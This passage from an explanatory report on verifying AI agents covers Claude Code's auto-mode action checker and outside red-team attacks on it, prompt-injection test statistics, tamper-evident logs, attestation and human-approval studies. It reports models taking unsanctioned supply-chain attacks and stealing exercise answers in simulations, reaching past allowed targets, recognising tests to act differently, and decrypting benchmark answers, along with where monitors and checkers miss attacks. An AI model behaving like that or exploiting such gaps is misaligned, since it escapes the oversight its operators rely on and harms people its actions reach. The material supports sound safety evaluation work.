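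The checking model reads what the user wrote and the actions the agent has requested, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the checker's decisions, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the checker through a tool's output. But the checker sometimes lacks a relevant fact. For example, if the agent asks to cancel a job, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. A separate scanner reads the tool results and warns the agent when they appear to contain an attack.

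The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model reviews the same material again with written reasoning, and this second answer is final. The agent receives the reason for each refusal and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

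In Anthropic's early tests, the quick stage alone stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. With both stages, the false alarm rate was 0.4%, which is low enough to work with. But the second stage let through some actions that the quick stage had rightly stopped. The share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

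Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so with sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the check may miss more of it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change, and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

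### Outside attacks on the check

By August 2026 Anthropic had strengthened the check and published further tests. In one, the check blocked 89% of the planted commands that human testers mostly approved. Two outside groups also attacked it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then changed the check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether code was going to a public or private destination.

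Apollo next tested the check on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, it would have missed 120 out of 1,000 and caught 880. The new version would catch 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the 880, leaving 78 misses, a rate nearer 8% than 7%. That is still a clear improvement, and because it appeared on unseen attacks, it cannot have come only from patching the examples Anthropic had received.

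Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo designed its attacks to find where the check fails, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The rate of harm depends on both the miss rate and how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If it did so once in 10,000 calls and the check missed 7% of those attempts, seven dangerous actions would get through in every million calls. Apollo's test does not measure how often the agent makes such attempts, or how that would change if an attacker controlled the web pages the agent reads.

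The other evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, concerned instructions hidden in outside material to turn an agent against its user. Its testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and ran each one 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. For each model, the formula gives an upper limit of

*1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%*

if all 720 attempts were independent. But ten runs of one scenario contain the same hidden instructions in the same setting. A model that resists them once will probably resist them again, just as a lock that one key doesn't open won't open on the tenth try with that key. If the repeats add nothing, the sample is the 72 scenarios, and the limit becomes

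*1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4%*

The truth probably lies in between. Survey statisticians measure how similar repeats are with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when the repeats are independent and 1 when they always agree. The 720 attempts are equivalent to 720/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, that is about 131 attempts, which gives a limit of about 2.3%. We cannot estimate ρ from a record without any failures, so a cautious reader should use 4%.

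In ordinary use, the share of sessions in which an attack succeeds could be far lower than 0.4% or 4%, because most of what an agent reads contains no attack. Where someone is attacking, the share could be higher, because the 72 scenarios were not a random sample of the attacks users will face. The attackers had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and people who could practise on the current version might find more effective attacks.

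In comparison runs, the same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Codex's own automated reviewer switched on, so the attacks can work. Against the recent Claude models without auto mode, they succeeded only 0.09% of the time. With so few successes to prevent, the evaluation could hardly measure what auto mode adds, and it is better evidence about the models themselves.

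### When the situation or the system changes

The formula assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the cases in use. Adding more cases from a different source narrows the limit, but the limit still doesn't apply to the cases in use. Results can differ even between tests that sound very similar. GPT-6 Astra has a clean record on one test of whether it respects boundaries and a poor record on another.

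Two tests ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test, the model worked on very hard hacking exercises while a nearby service, outside the permitted target, offered a way to steal the answer. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on such services in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, including attempts to get harmful code into other people's software. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra conducted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

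When AISI stated explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, the number fell to 2 runs in 500. That was a large drop, but a rate of 0.4% would still be far too high for an action that must never happen. Six days after publishing its result of zero, OpenAI cautioned that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

Tests can use real work to come closer to actual use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own employees, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra produce a new one with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the new turns (0.063%) for serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without approval, compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is more informative about everyday coding than any set of traps, but it covers only OpenAI's staff, who may use the model differently from customers,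 and counts only the misconduct that the monitor recognised.

A test record also becomes weaker evidence when the system is updated. In Apollo's retest, a change that made the check better overall let through some attacks that the previous version would have stopped. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July. By the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results.

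The shop faces the same problem whenever its supplier updates the model. It can easily rerun the old cases to check whether the update broke anything that used to work. But it needs new cases to establish a new upper limit on the failure rate, and preparing 3,000 of them with known answers may take weeks. With 300, it could rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

### Models that recognise tests

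A model can also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Testing then changes the failure rate it is meant to measure, so even a perfectly chosen sample of test cases gives a wrong estimate.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) separates a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to consider whether it is being tested and act on the conclusion. Models have had the ability for some time. On an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, the best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work. A score of 0.95 means that, given one random test transcript and one random real one, the model rates the test as more test-like 95% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models studied, a simple classifier reading the model's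 internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance.

Developers most often measure whether a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This gives a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Such remarks were rarer in GPT-5.6 Sol than in a version of GPT-5.5, but Apollo warned, in a statement quoted by Forkast, that the awareness might only have become less visible. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a different method, taken from the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines the model's internal signals, and a judging model scores whether recognising the test shaped a concrete choice.

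Fortune (2025) gave an early figure in its report on Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models can't be ranked from the table because its measures differ too much.

| Model | Tests | Sign of recognition | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's audits, in Fortune | The model says so | About 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks, by OpenAI | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
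| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests at maximum effort, in OpenAI's card | Written reasoning | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audits, quoted by cheema | Internal signals linked to a choice | 43% |

Comparisons that use the same method do show a rise in evaluation awareness. GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of recognizing the test in 2.8% of the replayed coding tasks, less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's share. On Anthropic's measure, three earlier models scored between 32% and 36%. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the new model's increased signs of evaluation awareness, compared with GPT-6 Astra, among the card's main findings.

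A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most when the model acts on it, and studies disagree about how often that happens. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on one task, which added a sentence to the instructions saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make the model look much better behaved in tests than it is in use.

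In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real situations, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. This may explain part of the disagreement, because peralice also told the model, in the added sentence, that the benchmark measured its behaviour.

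A bad result can therefore also mislead. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. AISI does not treat this as reassuring, because in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of bounds.

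A model that detects it is being tested may also try to exploit the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers.

Suppose a model recognises half of the shop's 3,000 test cases as tests and is careful only in those. Only the other 1,500 then count as evidence, and the zero-failure limit doubles to about 20 failures in 10,000. If the model recognises every case, a clean record puts no limit on its failure rate with real customers. The refund gate does not have this weakness, because it makes the same comparison for test and real requests.

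Developers mainly respond by making tests more realistic. Anthropic called its 2025 findings an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. OpenAI's replayed tasks go further, since the conversations are real up to the last turn. OpenAI showed another model the original ending and Astra's simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. OpenAI also repeated its comparison without the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so test recognition stated in the reasoning does not account for the improvement, though unstated recognition still could.

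Some researchers try to stop a model from recognising tests by adjusting its internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used this method to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a customer like the shop does not have. The researchers had also trained in the behaviour themselves, so their success may not carry over to behaviour that arose unplanned.

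After three days with GPT-6 Astra, the outside evaluator Apollo Research withheld its assessment of the model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. Apollo had seen low rates of misconduct but judged that they were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo Research (2026) expects this problem to grow, since more capable models should be better at hiding that they recognise a test.

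OpenAI is starting to track how behaviour differs between tests and production by comparing similar decisions in each. The shop could do the same by matching test cases with real refunds of the same kind, if it has a reliable record of what the agent did with real customers.

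## Signed records and hardware attestation of what the system did

The shop keeps the log of real refunds on its own computers, so it could change the log later. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. If the shop holds the key, signing the log doesn't help, because the shop could sign the altered version too. An auditor or payment provider who relies on the log needs a way to detect changes that doesn't depend on the shop's honesty.

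### Chaining the entries

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it.

SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. It multiplies the previous entry's hash by 7, adds the order number and the amount in euros, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose a fault in the gate let through a refund of €240, over the limit of €200 a case.

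| Entry | Order | Amount | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1041 | €60 | 000 | 0 + 1041 + 60 = 1101 | 101 |
| 2 | 1042 | €240 | 101 | 707 + 1042 + 240 = 1989 | 989 |
| 3 | 1043 | €160 | 989 | 6923 + 1043 + 160 = 8126 | 126 |

Someone at the shop then changes €240 to €140 to hide the breach. Recalculating entry 2 now gives 889, but entry 3 still contains 989, so anyone who checks the chain finds the mismatch.

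A more careful forger would also put 889 into entry 3 and recalculate its hash, which becomes 426. The log is then consistent, and only someone who knows that the final hash used to be 126 can tell that it has changed. The shop therefore has to regularly give its latest hash to an outside party. Because these hashes have only three digits, the forger could still adjust other amounts until the last hash came out as 126 again. Nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256.

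In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured what each part of such a scheme contributes. They tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry exists to reveal the change. It also missed every fork, in which an operator keeps two consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. When hashes were also published outside, the checks caught all the tampering, including the forks.

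Their recorder groups entries into batches of 100 and combines their hashes in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. It publishes only that last hash, linked to the one from the previous batch. To prove later that an entry belongs to a batch, the operator reveals only that entry and seven hashes, which keeps the other customers' refunds private. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries on a cheap blockchain would cost about $2.30.

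The operator can still rewrite any entry made since the last published hash. If a hash is published after every 100 entries, an agent that makes one entry a second fills a batch in under two minutes. The shop handles about 27 refunds a day, so at one entry per refund, a batch would take nearly four days. The shop would do better to publish its latest hash every hour, however few entries there are.

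*Agent Flight Recorder* recommends using a blockchain as the outside party when those involved have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust, but says a timestamping service or a shared public log may otherwise be cheaper and simpler. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if the operator runs an append-only log itself, readers must still trust the operator. The shop's payment provider could hold the hashes, since it already handles every refund and has little reason to help the shop hide one.

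A customer may also ask the shop to erase her personal data, but deleting her entry would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that chains hashes of the personal details and stores the details separately in encrypted form. The operator can then erase the details, and the chain still verifies.

### What an unbroken chain leaves out

A hash chain protects entries only after they are written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software around a coding agent write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain check, because the software had calculated the chain over the false entries.

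Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran it exactly as released and found these or similar gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each record looked complete.

Even careful readers did not reliably detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues gave people records that each had one well-disguised alteration, the majority verdict was correct for 37% of those records. The readers also wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered records.

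Checking the agent's record against a second one worked much better. The researchers' test environment kept its own ledger of what passed between the model and the agent's software. By comparing the two, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

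Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a log's completeness cannot be established from the log alone. In the shop example, the agent might make two proper refunds in a month, or it might make the same two and a third that breaks the limit and that the shop leaves out of the log. The two logs would be identical, including their signatures and hashes, so no method that reads only the log can return the right verdict in both cases.

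To confirm that the agent stayed within its limits, an auditor needs evidence from outside the shop that would reveal any refund missing from the records. Showing that the agent exceeded its limits is easier, because one authenticated refund over the limit is enough.

Zhao describes a hypothetical firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three such emails, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao classifies the fourth email as "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it.

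The shop already has a second record in the payment provider's statements, and it should compare them with its log. A payment missing from the log suggests that the log left something out, while a log entry with no matching payment may be made up or may record a payment that failed. The comparison covers only money that the provider handles. If the refund agent still had its login to the old voucher tool, vouchers it issued there could be missing from both records.

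### Proof of Execution

By the time the shop finds a missing entry this way, the money has gone. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a stricter design, which makes the entry a condition of the payment, and a way to check the resulting record. Rhodes and Kang both work for a vendor, AlphaBitCore, and have built only a small prototype.

In this scheme, three objects describe each run of an agent. The *contract* states on whose behalf the agent acts, what it may do, which version of the policy applies and when the permission expires. The *event stream* is a signed and chained record of the steps taken. The *replay context* holds what is needed to repeat the run, including the versions of the model and tools, the random seeds and copies of outside inputs. For a refund, those inputs would include the order details the shop's database returned at the time.

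Rhodes and Kang separate four components so that an agent cannot act and then certify its own conduct. The planner, which is the AI agent, proposes actions but has no authority to carry them out. The gate allows or refuses each action and signs its decision. The effector performs the permitted actions, and the recorder seals the event stream.

A separate program examines the finished record. It accepts the run only if the record is well formed and all of the following hold:

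- The run began with a signed permission under a contract that was in force and that nobody had revoked.
- Every action with an effect refers to an earlier signed decision in which the gate allowed it.
- No effect followed from a request that the gate refused.
- The signatures, hashes and order of the entries are correct.
- The inputs declared for each step match the copies saved for replay.

Rhodes and Kang prove that if the gate and recorder are sound, a run that passes these checks can still break the rules in only a few ways. Someone could forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash, which is practically impossible with good cryptography. The only other possibilities are deployment failures: an unrecorded effect, an undeclared input or a faulty clock.

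The guarantee therefore depends largely on the record containing every effect. The checking program cannot test this, because an unrecorded payment leaves no entry to examine.

The design supports the assumption by giving only the effector the credentials to make changes. Before each change, the effector must send an entry to the recorder and wait for a sealed receipt. As long as both rules hold, no payment can happen without an entry. A crash after the receipt could leave an entry for a payment that never went out, but the provider's statement would show that the payment wasn't made.

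A leaked password or a tool left on by mistake is enough to break the guarantee. Kodathala tested two agent systems with an outside gateway while leaving their built-in tools for commands, files and web access switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive step, so the gateway never received a request it could refuse.

In the prototype, the extra steps added about 2.7 milliseconds to a single action that normally takes 4.1 milliseconds, an increase of 65.9%. A batch of 50 parallel actions took 4.4% longer. Neither delay would matter much for the refund agent, since the model calls in Kodathala's experiments took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

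Rhodes and Kang ran everything on one machine. In 10,000 trials of each attack, the checking program rejected every record in which an action had skipped the gate or someone had altered an entry. They point out that this result follows from the program's design, so the trials confirm that the mechanism works as designed but do not test its security in a real organisation.

They also acknowledge that a run can pass every check and still do harm if its contract authorises the harm. The 25 refunds paid to the fraudsters with photographs would pass, because each was within the written limits.

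### Attestation by secure hardware

If the shop runs the gate and the recorder itself, it also controls their signing keys, so it could replace the gate with a program that approves everything and signs its decisions with the same keys. Remote attestation can expose this substitution.

Some processors and cloud services can run a program inside an *enclave*, an area isolated from the rest of the machine. When the program loads, the hardware calculates a hash of its code, which engineers call a measurement. On request, the hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and some data from the program. The signing key belongs to the hardware platform, so the operator cannot forge the statement.

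*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that people use over the internet. A developer may claim that a safety check, or guardrail, screens everything the agent writes, but users cannot see whether it runs. The developer also wants to keep the agent's instructions secret.

In one system, the developer loads a public program containing the guardrail into an enclave on AWS. The hardware measures the program, and the developer then adds the private agent, which the measurement does not cover. The program passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail. When an answer needs proof, the hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the answer.

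The user calculates the expected measurement from the published code and compares it with the signed one. She also checks the platform's signature and confirms that the hash matches her message and the answer she received. All this takes about five milliseconds.

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected the tampering every time.

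Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8, which a business handling hundreds of refunds could probably afford.

The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it ran. On a set of chatbot conversations, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe material, and about 40% of the items it flagged were harmless. The unsafe answers it missed could still carry a valid attestation.

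A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues therefore write that their method "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

The agent's language model and Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave, on outside services that the measured program called, so users have to trust that those services ran the right models. They also have to trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key. In a demonstration on Telegram, the signed data included the answer but not the user's message, so the attestation did not prove which question the agent was answering.

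Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that the certificates cloud systems issue to running programs have a similar limit. A certificate identifies the process but does not guarantee "what that process will do next".

Attestation is more useful when somebody has proved what the measured program will do. The shop could run its refund gate in an enclave and publish the code with a proof that the gate never approves more than €5,000 a day. Before paying, the payment provider could check that the gate's measurement matches the published code.

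Attestation might also help with missing entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the gateway to an agent's tools inside an enclave, so that readers of the log need not rely on the operator's claim that recording was switched on. The authors leave this for future work and warn that a stolen attestation key, or a route to the tools that bypasses the enclave, would still defeat it.

### Facts signed by outside institutions

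Even a genuine gate with proved rules can make a wrong decision if the shop's database gives it a false card number. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that the institutions that know the facts sign them. The idea comes from how societies already control serious acts. A doctor prescribing a controlled drug, for instance, needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, each from a different authority.

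In the proposed system, an agent first declares its intended action. A central hub returns a random identifier and a list of required facts. The agent collects a signed statement from the source responsible for each fact, and every statement contains the identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks that the statements are genuine, complete, current and meant for this action, then applies a fixed rule. The hub refuses the action if any statement is missing.

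In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent tries to release new software. The testing service must sign a statement that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code. The review system must sign one that at least two reviewers approved, and a security scanner must sign one that it found no serious vulnerabilities. The agent carries these statements to the hub but cannot forge them, because it doesn't have the sources' keys. It also cannot reuse statements from an earlier release, because they contain a different identifier.

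Signed records could make one of the shop's inexact limits exact. The gate could enforce "refund only goods that arrived damaged" by requiring a damage report signed by the courier. The fraudsters who submitted photographs would then not have received refunds.

But the new rule would also turn away an honest customer whose kettle broke inside an undamaged box. A courier that has to pay for damage may also be reluctant to report it. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true, so a careless or compromised source undermines every decision that depends on its statements.

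The facts can also change between the signature and the action. For example, a card may be reported stolen a minute after the bank has cleared it. A short expiry time reduces this risk, but the agent must then collect new statements more often. Salfeld-Nebgen considers the effort reasonable for serious actions and possibly excessive for routine ones. He gives a working example but does not measure its delays.

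### Records of human approvals

In the software example, two of the signed facts are approvals by reviewers. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes evidence of who an agent is, evidence that its request was authorised and evidence of what it then did. None of these shows whether a person thought about the request before approving it.

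According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a record of a human decision should include the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any changes made.

| Question | What a record can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Who was asked? | The account that approved | Whether its owner or someone else decided |
| What did she see? | The contents of the screen | Whether she read and understood them |
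| How long did she take? | The time from request to answer | How much of it she spent on the case |
| What did she decide? | Approval, refusal or a change to a specific action | Whether she would have refused a bad one |

Identifying the approver is a practical problem now that AI agents work through people's accounts. Bashi AI, a London start-up that analyses loans, requires someone other than the author to approve every change to its main code. Manji (2026), the company's technical lead, examined its records in *Who Approved This?*. All 263 changes from 3 to 16 October 2026, excluding those by automated maintenance bots, had a valid approval on GitHub, which stores the code. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI coding agent using Manji's account.

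GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji. Sometimes the agent was passing on a decision he had made, and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent. He didn't record which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes a second person approved. He could trace the agents' part only because transcripts of their sessions survived, and the coding tool deletes those after about 30 days.

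Manji recommends separately recording who had the authority to decide and which account acted, and keeping agents' credentials away from the controls that govern those agents. Zhao's example of the firm that emails documents shows how this separation can reveal a violation. The agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email to a press address, but the firm's policy required permission from a separate server for that recipient and that attachment. The server's log was complete and contained no such permission, so the email broke the policy.

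The record of an approval also has to identify what the person approved. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not. In their design, the record includes the evidence shown to the reviewer, a hash of the exact item she approved and the version of the policy. Only one component holds the credential to act, and it does not act if the item has changed since the approval. In the shop, an agent with approval for a €60 refund could not use that approval to pay €160.

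The design was tested on records of 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. The test shows that a system can construct and check such records, but not how the design would work with live reviewers.

A faithful copy of the screen can show that an approval was uninformed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. One prompt asked for permission to run a program called setup.py but didn't show what the program would do. A reviewer who saw only that prompt could not have judged the program's effect. Even if the screen had shown everything she needed, the copy would not prove that she read it.

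Approval times are also informative in only one direction. An approval two seconds after four pages of correspondence appeared is good evidence that nobody read them, but a long delay is weak evidence that somebody did. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, their detailed comments fell by 22%, and the time before they responded rose about 3.5-fold. The study suggests that the code spent longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting it, but someone with only the timestamps might have concluded that the reviewers were becoming more careful.

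Successful interventions leave better evidence. For the coffee machine that the shop refunded twice, the log could record when the alert arrived, when the supervisor opened the case and when she cancelled the second payment. Those times would prove that she could intervene within eleven minutes on that occasion.

An approval proves only that a person or program using the account activated the button. The entry is the same whether the supervisor weighed the case first or clicked from habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

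A long record of approvals does not settle the matter when most requests are sound. Suppose one refund request in 100 is bad, and a careful supervisor refuses 90% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. She then refuses 0.9% of all requests. The chance that she approves 200 in a row is

*(1 − 0.009)²⁰⁰ ≈ 16%*

A record of 200 approvals without a refusal is only weak evidence of carelessness, even though a supervisor who approves everything would produce it every time. The shop could learn much more by adding 20 refunds it knows are wrong to her queue. A careful supervisor would approve about two of them, while a careless one would approve all 20.

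## Experiments on whether overseers notice and stop bad actions

The 20 wrong refunds that the shop could add to its supervisor's queue are planted errors, known faults that an experimenter gives an overseer to review without telling her which cases they are. In ordinary work, nobody knows how many bad actions a reviewer has approved, because nobody noticed the ones she missed. With planted errors, the experimenter knows the right answers in advance and only has to record the reviewer's decisions. The shop would have to make sure that no money is paid out when she approves a planted refund.

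A supervisor's catch rate is the share of planted errors that she stops. It means little on its own, because a supervisor who refused every refund would catch every planted error but also turn away every honest customer. The experimenter therefore has to include acceptable cases and report the false alarm rate, which is the share of those cases that she stops, alongside the catch rate.

### Good judgement or a low threshold

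In a hypothetical example, one supervisor, Anna, stops 80% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound refunds, while another, Bea, stops 95% and 32%. Bea catches more errors, but that may only be because she is more suspicious of everything.

Signal detection theory separates two things that a catch rate mixes together: how well a person can tell bad cases from good ones, and how much evidence she wants before she objects. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to people who oversee AI. In this theory, each case arouses some degree of suspicion. The suspicion follows one bell curve for sound cases and another, further to the right, for bad ones, and the reviewer objects whenever it passes her threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves measures how well she tells the cases apart:

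*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the two supervisors,

*Anna: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12*

*Bea: d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.32) = 1.64 + 0.47 = 2.11*

Bea is no better than Anna at recognising a bad refund. She objects on weaker evidence, and Anna could match her results by doing the same. Someone who tossed a coin over each refund would object to good and bad refunds at the same rate, giving a d′ of 0. Since z(100%) is infinite, researchers often add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which turns 20 catches out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21.

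The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives a formula for it. If only the costs of mistakes matter, the formula becomes

*required likelihood ratio = (sound cases ÷ bad cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)*

Suppose one refund in 100 is bad, a false alarm costs the shop €10 in time and goodwill, and a miss costs €200. Anna should then stop a refund only if what she sees is at least about five times as likely in a bad refund as in a sound one (99 sound refunds per bad one, multiplied by €10/€200). If an experimenter made half the cases bad, this threshold would fall to 0.05, and almost any doubt would justify refusing. People may therefore catch a larger share of bad refunds in an experiment full of planted errors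 than they would at work.

### What 1,053 testers approved

In the largest test of permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study concerned their approvals. Partway through each tester's session, the text of only one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and approving it ran nothing dangerous.

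The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Readers can calculate how often the testers and the check agreed from the published comparison.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of them. Blocking every command that either the testers or the check refused would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

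Testers who saw a dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through prompts quickly from the start.

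Anthropic published no false alarm rate for either side of this comparison, so it is unclear whether the testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, less willing to object, or both. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early on, which would give them a d′ (a measure of the ability to tell the two apart) of about 0.9. If they still refused 3% after 50 prompts, their d′ had dropped to about 0.2, and they had largely lost that ability. If they refused only 0.5% by then, their d′ was still about 0.9, and only their willingness to object had declined. A rest might restore the ability to tell commands apart, while a reluctance to object might call for different incentives.

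With so many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain how well the result applies elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may not have known which commands were normal. Anthropic also makes the product that the study favours. Even so, the commands were plainly dangerous, and correcting for these problems would have to raise the 13.6% catch rate a great deal before an organisation could rely on it.

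### Checks that miss the fault

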